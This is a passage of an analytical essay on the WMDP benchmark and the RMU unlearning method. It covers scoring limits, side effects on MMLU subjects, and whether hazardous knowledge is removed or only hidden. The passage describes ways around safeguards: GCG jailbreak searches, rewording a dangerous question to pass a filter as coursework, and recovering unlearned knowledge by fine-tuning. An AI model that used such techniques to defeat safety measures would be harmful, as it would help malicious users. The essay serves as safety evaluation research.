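- **A filter.** A separate model, LLaMA-2-7B, judged whether the question concerned topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, Zephyr-7B received an instruction to give a random wrong answer.
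- **A trained classifier.** They trained a small classifier on top of LLaMA-2-7B to tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions, using half of the questions for training.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| Classifier, on questions held out of its training | 31.7 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 6.45 |
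| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

Only the three guardrail rows are new measurements. The group copied the RMU and SSD scores from Li and colleagues' paper, and the figures for the original model are identical to the ones there. The comparison with RMU must come from a later revision than the March one, because RMU did not replace CUT until April.

The instruction beat LLMU on biology, MMLU and MT-Bench without any training. It did badly against RMU, removing 39% of above-chance accuracy on biology and 22% on cybersecurity, but also 36% on MMLU, so it damaged general knowledge nearly as much as knowledge of biology. The group calls it a quick check and doubts that it is a realistic competitor.

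The filter supports their case better. It left MMLU at 56.6%, within half a point of RMU, and was more selective than SSD. But it removed only 42% of above-chance accuracy on biology and 35% on cybersecurity, much less than RMU. The classifier matched RMU on biology but hardly affected cybersecurity. It also had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions, which Li and colleagues deliberately avoided. When the group trained the classifier on the WMDP text corpora instead, it distinguished the two kinds of question no better than chance. RMU trained only on text of that kind, and its effect still carried over to the questions.

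Comparing these scores is odd because models can get the same score for different reasons. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, while one that has it and follows an instruction to answer wrongly should score near zero, because it must know the right answer to avoid it reliably. Zephyr-7B scored 48.7% because it followed the instruction only some of the time. A model that followed it more often could easily have scored 31%, and the benchmark would not distinguish it from a model trained with RMU.

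The usual objection to prompting is that it leaves the weights unchanged, so a jailbreak that gets the model to ignore the instruction recovers everything. Li and colleagues gave this reason for preferring unlearning to refusal. The group that studied prompting partly concedes the point. They assumed a curious user who doesn't try to defeat the safeguard, and they agree that prompting may be easier to attack because the original data is still in the weights.

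The reply is stronger against the instruction than against the filter. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the model only through an API, and fine-tuning a copy of the model doesn't affect a filter on the provider's side. The attacker would have to word a dangerous question so that it passes for coursework, which may not be very hard. The reply also depends on RMU removing something, which accuracy on WMDP cannot establish. The group's broader complaint is that the standard tests measure only a model's outputs, so they can't credit a method for changing its internals. I think that complaint still holds, even though RMU has the better numbers.

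### What picking a letter leaves out

WMDP gives the model four answer options per question, but someone who wants help with a weapon would ask it to recall facts without options, put the steps in order, and work out why a step failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't test whether a model will give a user hazardous information in a helpful and timely way, and that some hazards may show up only in tests of a whole task. They suggest that benchmarks of open-ended conversation may assess future models better.

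In the paper's own results, Zephyr-7B still answered 59.5% of the biology questions correctly after LLMU, but its MT-Bench grade was 1.00. That is the lowest possible average, so the judge must have given every reply the lowest grade. Judged by its WMDP score, this model is almost as dangerous as the original, even though it could not have explained anything to a user.

Li and colleagues tested the conversation of RMU models only on harmless subjects. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed how researchers had tested twelve unlearning methods. They likewise found that the original evaluation of RMU used both multiple-choice and free-form tests for what the model should keep, but only multiple choice for what it should forget. They argue that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning because it doesn't measure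 how the model behaves when it writes.

For RMU in particular, free-form tests suggest that the unlearned model gives an attacker even less help than its multiple-choice accuracy might imply. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested Zephyr-7B both ways. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% after RMU, close to the 51.7% and 29.4% that Li and colleagues' scores give when the biology and cybersecurity questions are pooled. When the model had to complete answers in its own words and another language model graded them, the average grade fell from 5.92 to 1.89. Much of the unlearned model's output was one token repeated over and over. This doesn't resemble ordinary ignorance, since a person who had never studied virology would say so or give a wrong answer in a normal sentence.

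The four-letter scoring rule hides this behaviour because it considers only the tokens A, B, C and D, even when the model is much more likely to produce another token. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared scoring rules on Zephyr-7B and on the same model after RMU and after NPO (negative preference optimization). They used the first 100 questions of each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for a short piece of added text that would bring out the right answer, and they counted a success if the text was short enough. They defined "right answer" in three ways.

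| What counts as the right answer | Effect of RMU | Effect of NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three letters | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The correct letter beats every token in the vocabulary | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| The model writes out the correct answer | Fewer successes on biology and cybersecurity | More successes than the original model |

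RMU lowers the success rate under all three scoring rules on the subjects it targeted, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the rule. For NPO, even the direction of the effect depends on the rule. The individual rates are rough, with 100 questions per subject, so the safer conclusion is that a single scoring rule can't rank unlearning methods. Li and colleagues' headline table uses the rule under which RMU had the smallest effect here.

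Some WMDP questions can't be made free-form because they make sense only with their answer options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies filtering hazardous text out of a model's pretraining data, used OpenAI's o3 model to sort the biology questions by whether they could be asked without options. A test built only from those that could would also avoid the longest-option problem, but it would be smaller and less varied.

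The MMLU scores are also limited because the questions seldom mention anything in the forget set, and RMU's effect depends on what is in the text. *Position* (2024) replaced a random wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by 28%. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion of the score, it is many times the one-point loss in the headline table. A user whose harmless question contains such a term may get a much worse model than an MMLU score of 57.1% implies.

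## How precisely the removal hit its target

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, but scores fell far more in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues report separate results for four subjects. Virology and computer security are closest to the hazardous material, while college biology and college computer science are less closely related to it.

| MMLU subject | Questions | Before RMU | After RMU | Share of above-chance accuracy removed |
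|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 50% |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 11% |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 4% |

The question counts come from EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a benchmarking toolkit.

In virology, correct answers fell from 87 to 43, and guessing would give 41 or 42. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, its actual target, so by this measure it damaged ordinary virology at least as badly. The WMDP paper counts general biology as knowledge a model should keep, and Li and colleagues say their method unlearned too much when it removed introductory virology.

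MMLU's virology questions are poor. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) audited the benchmark and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, compared with an estimated 6.49% for MMLU overall. Even GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on virology in the first release of the WMDP paper, compared with 93.9% on college biology. Faulty questions make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they can't explain why the same model gave 44 fewer correct answers to the same questions after RMU. If anything, they make the forgetting look smaller than it was, because knowing virology doesn't help with a question whose answer key is wrong.

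The drop in college biology is harder to be sure about because it amounts to only seven answers. The unmodified Zephyr-7B scored 65.3% on college biology in the first release of the WMDP paper and 68.1% in the second, a difference of four answers that probably came from a change in the prompt or the test software. The seven-answer loss may be real, but it is not much larger than that difference. The one-answer loss in college computer science is too small to be meaningful.

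After RMU, the model kept half of its above-chance accuracy on computer security but almost none on virology. The training text may explain this difference. Li and colleagues filtered the cybersecurity corpus to favour detailed procedures and exclude textbook material, whereas the biology corpus consisted of research papers, which usually explain background before their results. Training on the cybersecurity corpus would therefore be less likely to remove textbook concepts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the computer security score has a standard error of about five points.

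CUT, the method that RMU replaced, had the same problem, and Li and colleagues' first release shows what it did to the larger Yi-34B.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B with CUT | Yi-34B with CUT |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
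| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Yi-34B initially scored much higher than Zephyr-7B on computer security, and its score fell 38 points after unlearning. Its college computer science score also fell 15 points, which is too much to be chance and suggests that the forgetting spread beyond security into ordinary computing. These results are for CUT, so they are only a rough guide to how RMU affects a larger model.

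### Why the MMLU average barely moved

Virology and computer security together have 266 questions. EvalScope counts 14,042 in the whole test, slightly fewer than the 14,079 in the original MMLU paper, so the two subjects make up 1.9% of it. RMU cost Zephyr 44 correct answers in virology and 20 in computer security, which lowers the average by

$$\frac{44 + 20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.0046$$

or just under half a point. If RMU had reduced both subjects exactly to guessing, the average would have fallen by 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at the MMLU average could therefore miss the complete loss of both subjects.

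The calculation assumes that every question counts equally. Li and colleagues' tool, lm-evaluation-harness, now scores MMLU this way, according to its current documentation, *Groups & Benchmarks*. Older versions may have behaved differently, since EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* list a fix to how the tool weights tasks by size. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the two damaged ones would still lower the average by less than one point, about 0.8.

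When every MMLU question counts equally, Zephyr lost roughly 140 correct answers, 64 of them in virology and computer security. These two subjects contain 1.9% of the questions but account for nearly half the loss, and accuracy across the other 55 subjects combined fell by about half a point. Yi-34B lost about 550 correct answers under CUT, only 86 of them in those two subjects.

Testing a model on every MMLU subject can still miss side effects, because MMLU doesn't cover every subject that a customer may care about. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) tries to predict side effects by comparing the model's internal features before and after training and identifying the topics of those that changed. It applied RMU with the original settings to Zephyr-7B and two Llama models, and checked its predictions against MMLU, which can only confirm side effects on the subjects it tests.

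### Chemistry as a control

RMU did not train on chemistry, so WMDP's 408 chemistry questions can show whether the forgetting spread to another hazardous subject. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on them both before and after RMU.

This is good evidence that RMU did not simply make the model worse at answering four-choice questions, but weaker evidence that chemistry knowledge survived intact. The score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and it could stay the same if some answers went from right to wrong and as many went from wrong to right.

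The result also suggests that RMU responds to subject matter rather than danger. WMDP's chemistry questions cover the making and use of chemical weapons, so a method that had learned to recognise weapons-related text might have lowered that score too. A developer who removes only biology and cybersecurity knowledge keeps a model that is usable for chemistry but no less hazardous in that subject.

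CUT was less precise. It lowered the chemistry score from 44.2% to 40.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% on Yi-34B, or 15 to 17 fewer correct answers per model. The table uses results from the first release to compare CUT with older methods, giving the change in Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percentage points.

| | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | −36.2 | −29.5 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
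| SCRUB | −22.1 | −11.4 | −11.8 | −4.6 |
| SSD | −10.3 | −12.0 | −16.7 | −8.3 |
| LLMU | −6.0 | −12.1 | −11.1 | −4.9 |

The older methods lowered virology scores less than CUT did, but they also removed much less of the hazardous biology and lowered college biology and chemistry scores more. SSD and LLMU lowered college biology scores more than hazardous biology scores. CUT removed most of the hazardous material and barely affected college biology, so it did distinguish between the two, though it removed too much virology. RMU's scores on Zephyr show the same pattern, with a somewhat larger loss in college biology and none in chemistry.

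### The withheld biology questions

The virology scores show that RMU removed too much. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and these test whether RMU also left hazardous knowledge in the model. A model could score low on the public questions and still answer these more dangerous ones.

Li and colleagues compared Zephyr-7B's and Yi-34B's accuracy on the public and withheld questions and found that it was similar on both sets, before and after unlearning. Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell by more than 30 points, so its score on the withheld ones must have fallen by a similar amount. This supports the benchmark's assumption that removing knowledge close to the dangerous material also removes some of the dangerous material itself.

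The comparison is limited evidence that removing the knowledge tested by the public questions also removes more sensitive knowledge. With 122 withheld questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so RMU could have removed noticeably less of the sensitive knowledge without the comparison showing it. The biology forget set consists of the papers used to write the benchmark's questions and may include papers used for the withheld ones, in which case the test measures generalisation less than it seems to. The withheld questions are also multiple-choice, so they don't directly test whether a model can give instructions that someone could follow.

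The match is also weak evidence of precision. Two models, each tested before and after unlearning, give four pairs of scores, and in the two pairs from after unlearning, both scores are close to chance. Almost any two biology tests would give matching scores if the model had lost the whole field. Zephyr also lost nearly all its ordinary virology, so the results on the withheld questions show that the forgetting was broad enough, but they can't show that it targeted anything narrower than virology.

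### Removing physics, law or economics

Virology may be an unfair test, since even specialists disagree about which parts of it are dangerous. The runs that removed physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B are a cleaner test, because those subjects are fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. The table compares RMU's scores on each subject with its scores on a related subject that it should have left intact.

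| Subject removed | MMLU subjects it covers | Accuracy | Neighbour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | High school, conceptual and college physics (488 questions) | 38.8 → 27.0 | College and high school mathematics (370) | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | International and professional law (1,655) | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence (108) | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | High school macroeconomics and microeconomics (628) | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics (114) | 45.6 → 41.2 |

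Li and colleagues say that each subject has more than 1,000 questions, but by EvalScope's counts only law does.

The clearest failure was in law, where RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on jurisprudence, the theory of law, by 34 points. That was 74% of its above-chance accuracy on the subject, compared with 91% for law itself. Accuracy on mathematics fell only five points, but the model had scored barely above chance on it, and RMU removed more than half of that margin. The model answered only five fewer econometrics questions correctly, which could be chance.

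Testing one neighbour per subject is a narrow check, and the MMLU totals allow a wider one. Removing law should lower the total, because law is 12% of MMLU, so the wider check counts only the correct answers lost in other subjects. The law score fell by 28.9 points on 1,655 questions, which is about 480 answers, while the score across all of MMLU fell by 4.1 points, which is about 580. The model therefore lost about 100 correct answers outside law. For the other two subjects, the same calculation leads to a different conclusion from the neighbour scores.

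| Subject removed | Answers lost in that subject | Answers lost across MMLU | Answers lost elsewhere | Average fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 60 | 210 | 150 | 1.1 points |
| Law | 480 | 580 | 100 | 0.8 points |
| Economics | 210 | 510 | 300 | 2.2 points |

These figures are not in the paper, and rounding in the published percentages makes each of them uncertain by about 15 answers. They suggest that unlearning economics did the most harm overall, even though it had little effect on econometrics. Li and colleagues single out law and treat economics as much like physics, which understates the harm from unlearning economics. The ranking depends on how the subjects are weighted. If the test software gave all 57 subjects equal weight, accuracy on other subjects would have fallen by about three percentage points after unlearning law and two and a half after unlearning economics,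 so law would again be the worst. Under either weighting, all three runs harmed subjects that RMU was not meant to affect.

Dang and colleagues repeated these tests with Adaptive RMU, their variant of the method, and the model lost much more accuracy on material it was meant to keep. With the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell to 27.0% on economics, 26.4% on law and 23.8% on physics, but it also fell from 58.9% to 39.4% on the MMLU questions the model was meant to keep answering. At layer 13, accuracy on those questions fell by less than four points, but the model still scored 45.5% on economics and 44.1% on law. Every layer between 3 and 16 that brought all three subjects close to chance also lowered accuracy on the rest by at least 13 points. The original method may do better than the variant, but these numbers make it less likely that Li and colleagues' results came from one unlucky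 setting.

### No signal about where to stop

Li and colleagues attribute the excess removal to their use of Wikitext as the retain set, which gives the model no training signal for distinguishing hazardous material from related harmless material.

A sentence from an introductory virology course is in neither the forget set nor Wikitext, so neither term of the loss applies to it directly. The effect of RMU on it depends on which neurons it activates. If those are mostly the neurons that training has used to recognise the forget set, RMU changes the sentence's representation along with those of the hazardous text. Both would contain words like "virus", "host" and "replication". A sentence about cell walls or sorting algorithms activates fewer of these neurons and is mostly unaffected. The scores fit this account, since the damage on Zephyr-7B shrinks roughly with distance from the forget set,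 from virology through computer security and college biology to chemistry.

But the forget set is also partly to blame. A research paper on a dangerous virus contains a good deal of ordinary virology, and the forget loss applies equally to every token. The problem is clearer in the law test. Its forget set came from law textbooks, which presumably discuss legal theory, yet Li and colleagues counted the loss of jurisprudence as an error, even though only the test categories separated it from the rest of law.

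Li and colleagues suggest that later methods use the subject-specific retain sets to give training a signal about where to stop. So far those sets have done worse than Wikitext, both in their runs and in Dang and colleagues' runs with Adaptive RMU. The diagnosis is right but incomplete, because a better retain set can help only if the hidden states at the loss layer already differ between the virology a student learns and the virology an attacker needs. At an early layer, they may not differ enough, since the two share most of their vocabulary.

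## Whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden

A low WMDP score does not show whether the facts are gone from the model or only inaccessible. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's internals and trying to recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues say a primary motivation for unlearning is that nobody should be able to recover the knowledge, even by using an optimiser to search for it.

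RMU's design gives some reason to suspect that the facts are still in the model. Training changes only three layers, so 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers and 57 of Yi-34B's 60 are unchanged. If MLPs hold a model's knowledge, as Li and colleagues think, any fact in the MLPs of the unchanged layers survives RMU, and training can at most have stopped the model from retrieving it. Facts that depended on the three changed MLPs may be gone. Li and colleagues do not estimate how many facts fall into each group, so settling the question requires testing the trained model.

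### Longer hidden states on hazardous text

In Yi-34B, Li and colleagues found that activation norms rose sharply on hazardous text after about 200 updates and hardly moved on general biology and computing text. This is good evidence that training had the effect the loss was designed to produce, and that the effect depends on the content of the text. But the comparison is a fairly easy test, because the general biology text left out papers that matched the topics of the WMDP questions. It therefore probably contains little of the virology that RMU made Zephyr-7B worse at.

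The norms also cannot settle whether the knowledge is gone, because a hidden state can become long in two quite different ways. Training might move every token's hidden state to the target $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$, or it might leave each original state in place and add $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ to it. Suppose the original states have length 10 and lie at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, and $c$ is 300, the value for Yi-34B. (The length of 10 is illustrative.)

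| | Every state moves to the target | Every state gains the target |
|---|---|---|
| New norm | 300 | 300.17 |
| Difference between two words | Zero | Same as before training |
| Forget loss | 0 | 100 |

A plot of norms would look the same whether every state moves to the target or has the target added to it. In the first case, the later layers can no longer distinguish one word from another. In the second, all the original content remains, but it is tiny next to the added vector, and the later layers were never trained to use it in that form. The forget loss favours the first case, but training stops after at most 500 updates and may end somewhere in between.

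### What the linear probes found

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a four-option question it computes one score for each letter:

$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad k \in \{A, B, C, D\}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at some layer, and the probe learns the weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and the constants $b_k$. It answers with the highest-scoring letter. If the right answer can be recovered from a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, the probe can do well even when the model's own output is wrong. Li and colleagues used probes because a model may hold knowledge that it does not express. The attacker they had in mind never sees hidden states, so could not use a probe.

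Probes trained on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested on the other half did only slightly better than chance at every layer of the unlearned models. This was true for both subjects and at each model size.

Scores slightly above 25% mean little here. The table gives the score that the highest-scoring layer would reach by chance if no layer held any information and the layers' scores were independent. Neighbouring layers are much alike, so the true chance scores are a little lower.

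| Subject | Test questions | Standard error | Luckiest of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers | Luckiest of Yi-34B's 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | About 636 | 1.7 points | 28.6% | 29.0% |
| Cybersecurity | About 993 | 1.4 points | 27.8% | 28.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RMU "causes a substantial alteration that prevents the recall of the unlearned information" rather than merely hiding it superficially. The probes support part of this conclusion by ruling out that the model computes the right answer in a plainly readable form and then declines to give it, which is roughly the worry with refusal training.

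The probe results have several other possible explanations, one of which is that the probes were too weak to find much in any model. A probe on Zephyr-7B has 16,388 parameters but trains on only half of the biology questions, about 636 examples. It can therefore fit its training questions perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Training the same probes on the original model would show how much they could find, but Li and colleagues describe probes only on the unlearned models.

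The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a probe that had learned only to recognise the longest option would have scored well above chance, but the probes did not. Either they were weak, or RMU had disturbed the hidden states so thoroughly that a linear probe could not detect even which option is longest. In the second case, the failure reflects general disruption on this kind of text and isn't specific evidence about biology knowledge.

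A hidden state can also contain information that no weighted sum of its entries can extract. Suppose two entries are each either 1 or −1, and the answer is A when they match and B when they differ. Neither entry alone helps predict the answer, and no straight line separates the A cases from the B cases, but a classifier that multiplied the two entries would be right every time.

The most important limit of probing is that it reads hidden states, while the facts are stored in the weights. A hidden state contains only what the model has computed for the current input. If the disturbance at layer 7 prevents later layers from looking up a fact, the fact never appears in a hidden state and no probe can find it, even though the weights that encode it may be intact. So the probes could fail at every layer whether RMU deleted the facts or only blocked access to them.

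Feng and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in tests for memorised text, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present, but a negative result does not settle whether it is.

### Two adversarial prompts

Li and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They took one question each from the biology and cybersecurity sets and reworded them slightly so that the original model refused both. GCG got the original model to answer both within 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100 GPU.

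Unlike the probes, this test has a control, since the same attack quickly succeeded on the original model. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and treat the result as a sign that the unlearning is resilient.

Two prompts can't support much more than that. If an attack works on a share $p$ of hazardous questions, and the two questions are a random draw, the chance that it fails on both is

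$$(1-p)^2$$

An attack that works on half of all questions would fail on two in a row 25% of the time, and one that works on 77% would do so about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the two failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 77%. Ruling out rates above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row. Each subject also had only one question, so the test gives little evidence about either subject.

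GCG's failure to recover the knowledge is also weak evidence of how a different attack would do. GCG became known as a way past refusals, but an unlearned model does not refuse. Its hidden states go wrong early in the network, so its output is noise, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack that overcomes refusals to repair this damage. GCG may also have failed because its search depends on small changes to the prompt measurably improving the reply. If the replies are close to noise, the search may have very little to follow. In that case, the failure would show that the model is hard to search, but not that the knowledge is gone.

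The gibberish suggests that RMU disrupts how the model processes such questions, whether or not it removes the facts. The free-form tests on Zephyr-7B suggested the same.

Against an attacker who can only type prompts, a reliable disruption may work as well as deletion. Two prompts are too few to show that the disruption is reliable.

### Recovery after fine-tuning

The first release of the WMDP paper includes a harder test of CUT, the method RMU replaced. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, and its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They conclude that CUT does not prevent relearning and so does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public.

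How strongly the recovery points to hidden knowledge depends on which text the model was trained on. In the first release, the plot's caption gives this as the cybersecurity forget set, but the accompanying paragraph gives it as the retain set. If it was the retain set, which is ordinary computing material, it could hardly have taught the model how attacks work, and the recovery would be strong evidence that the knowledge was there all along. If it was the forget set, the model may have learned some of the answers from that text.

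Even then, relearning is probably not the whole explanation. The forget set is small and, by the word-matching test in *SHRED*, covers fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions, so training on it is unlikely to have taught the model everything it had lost. But the original models knew few of the answers (Zephyr-7B scored only 19 points above chance), so the unlearned models would not have had to relearn much.

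Fine-tuning can raise accuracy even when a model has no relevant knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on some questions from a test about 200 fictitious authors, and its accuracy improved significantly on other questions that it had not seen. Phi-1.5 was released before the test was written, so it could not have known anything about these authors. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model answer them. Feng and colleagues warn against reading every recovery in accuracy as proof of failed unlearning.

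This warning applies only partly to Mistral-7B, which was fine-tuned on passages scraped from GitHub. Those would teach few habits useful for multiple-choice tests. A better test would give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the subject. If the unlearned model improved much faster, it must have kept some of the knowledge. Such a comparison model is expensive because it has to be trained from scratch without the hazardous material.

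Fine-tuning is also the most demanding of the three recovery tests. Earlier work cited by Feng and colleagues suggests that it tends to recover at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts or reading hidden states. The results are therefore consistent, since a model can withstand a weak probe and a short prompt search while still holding knowledge that further training brings back. The fine-tuning result comes from CUT, so it does not prove that RMU behaves the same way. But the methods share the features that matter most here, a loss on hidden states and changes to only three layers.

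Li and colleagues reply that their threat model excludes this attack because the provider keeps the weights private. That is reasonable, but customers can still fine-tune a copy through the API, and only a second round of unlearning by the provider would remove any knowledge they recover. The defence therefore works only if the provider never skips that step and unlearning works just as well on a copy that a customer has deliberately trained to resist it. Li and colleagues describe this sequence of fine-tuning and repeated unlearning but don't report a test of it.

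*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* offers no defence for models that anyone can download. It states that malicious actors can trivially reintroduce the missing information, and that the work will not address the resulting risk if open models come to match closed ones in capability.

### Weighing the claim of a substantial alteration

Li and colleagues are right that RMU substantially alters the hidden states on hazardous text, as the norms show. But they also argue from the activations that the knowledge is not just hidden, and a failed linear probe cannot show that, for the reasons above. RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged, and if those weights hold the facts, the knowledge is obscured but still present. The results as a whole, including the gibberish and the recovery after fine-tuning with CUT, fit better with the view that RMU mostly blocks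 access to knowledge the model still holds, though they don't prove it.

If RMU hid the knowledge without removing it, its advantage over refusal training is only a matter of degree. Later independent analysis, including a re-test in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, restored much of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

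## What later studies found when they ran the method again

Li and colleagues designed RMU, picked its settings and scored the results themselves, so other researchers' results are a useful check. RMU is now a common baseline in papers that propose a new unlearning method, but researchers get their RMU scores in different ways. Some train an RMU model themselves, which tests whether the method is repeatable. Others download a model that someone else trained, which tests only the scoring. The group that studied guardrails copied the 2024 figures, which tests neither the method nor the scoring.

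Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained RMU on Zephyr-7B in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Distinguishable Deletion*, using OpenUnlearning, a shared code framework for unlearning methods. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) trained it on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) downloaded an RMU version of Zephyr-7B and scored it again in *Unlearners Can Lie*.

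| Study | Model | ℓ / c / α | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, for reference | Zephyr-7B | 7 / 6.5 / 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, Wikitext as retain set | Zephyr-7B | Not stated / from a search / 1,200 | 64.7 → 28.8 | 44.8 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 56.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, same-subject retain set | Zephyr-7B | As above | 64.7 → 48.5 | 44.8 → 41.1 | 58.5 → 51.9 |
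| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Run through OpenUnlearning | 64.6 → 25.6 | 39.2 → 28.8 | 58.5 → 49.4 |
| Gu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Downloaded model | 64.7 → plotted only | Not tested | 58.5 → 57.5 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 3 / 400 / 300 | 58.6 → 31.5 | Not tested | 57.1 → 58.3 (a few subjects) |

With Wikitext as the retain set, Chen and colleagues' results were close to the original ones. RMU removed 90% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on biology, 85% on cybersecurity and 5% on MMLU, compared with 84%, 83% and 3% in the original 2024 run. The Gemma run removed 81% on biology, which suggests that RMU also works on a smaller model from another family once its settings are tuned.

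Yang and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 9.1 points. Everyone else who ran RMU on Zephyr with Wikitext, or downloaded the unlearned model, found a drop of one or two points.

### Questions, scoring or settings

Changes to the question set can't explain the disagreement. In April 2024, 489 of WMDP's 4,157 questions (12%) were removed, and all these studies came out at least ten months later. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, report 1,273 biology questions, the current count. The cut also made little difference to Zephyr-7B's scores without unlearning, which went from 65.5% to 63.7% in biology and from 42.9% to 44.0% in cybersecurity between the two releases of the WMDP paper. Some of that change may have come from the scoring, because the model's MMLU score also moved, from 58.5% to 58.1%, although the MMLU questions stayed the same.

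The untouched model has the same weights in every study, so its scores can be compared to check for differences in testing. On biology it got 63.7% in 2024 and 64.6% or 64.7% in all three later studies of Zephyr. The difference of about a point probably reflects a change in the test software or the prompt. The gap on cybersecurity is more troubling, because Yang and colleagues' starting score of 39.2% is about five points, or roughly 100 questions, below the others. Something in their set-up must differ, perhaps the prompt or the handling of long questions that contain code.

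Cybersecurity accuracy ended at 28.8% in their run, within a point of what the others found. It fell by 10.5 points, compared with about 16 in the others, because it started lower, so the smaller drop isn't necessarily a sign of weaker unlearning.

Differences in scoring don't explain the MMLU loss, since their model started from the same 58.5% as in two other studies. The settings are the likelier cause. Biology accuracy fell to chance in this run, further than in any other, and pushing hidden states harder tends to increase forgetting but reduce general ability. Dang and colleagues saw the same trade-off at some layers with their adaptive variant. Ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap either, since Yang and colleagues report a spread of ±2.4 points for their MMLU figure.

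RMU's ranking against newer methods depends on which run is used. Both studies below compared it with three other methods on Zephyr-7B. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. The figures show MMLU accuracy after unlearning, which was 58.5% beforehand.

| | RMU | SimNPO | NPO | Gradient difference |
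|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 49.4 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 44.4 |
| Gu and colleagues | 57.5 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 42.6 |

RMU is slightly behind SimNPO in one study and eight points ahead in the other. Yang and colleagues' method trains the model to have low confidence on hazardous text, then replaces low-confidence answers with a refusal. It scored 52.6% on MMLU and 25.7% on WMDP biology, which beats RMU as they ran it. The RMU model that Gu and colleagues downloaded scored about five points higher on MMLU than Yang's method, although RMU models like it usually score a few points higher on biology too.

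### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are close to zero. Each feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic, such as viral infection. Researchers can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by editing a few features as it runs. The 2024 study *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tried this on biology and concluded that RMU did better.

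Khoriaty and colleagues revised the technique for Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each feature was active on WMDP's biology forget set and on its general biology papers, discarded those that were common in the general papers, and kept the few most active on the hazardous text. Their two versions act on the model at layer 7:

- **Clamp Prime** watches five features and sets any that becomes active to −300.
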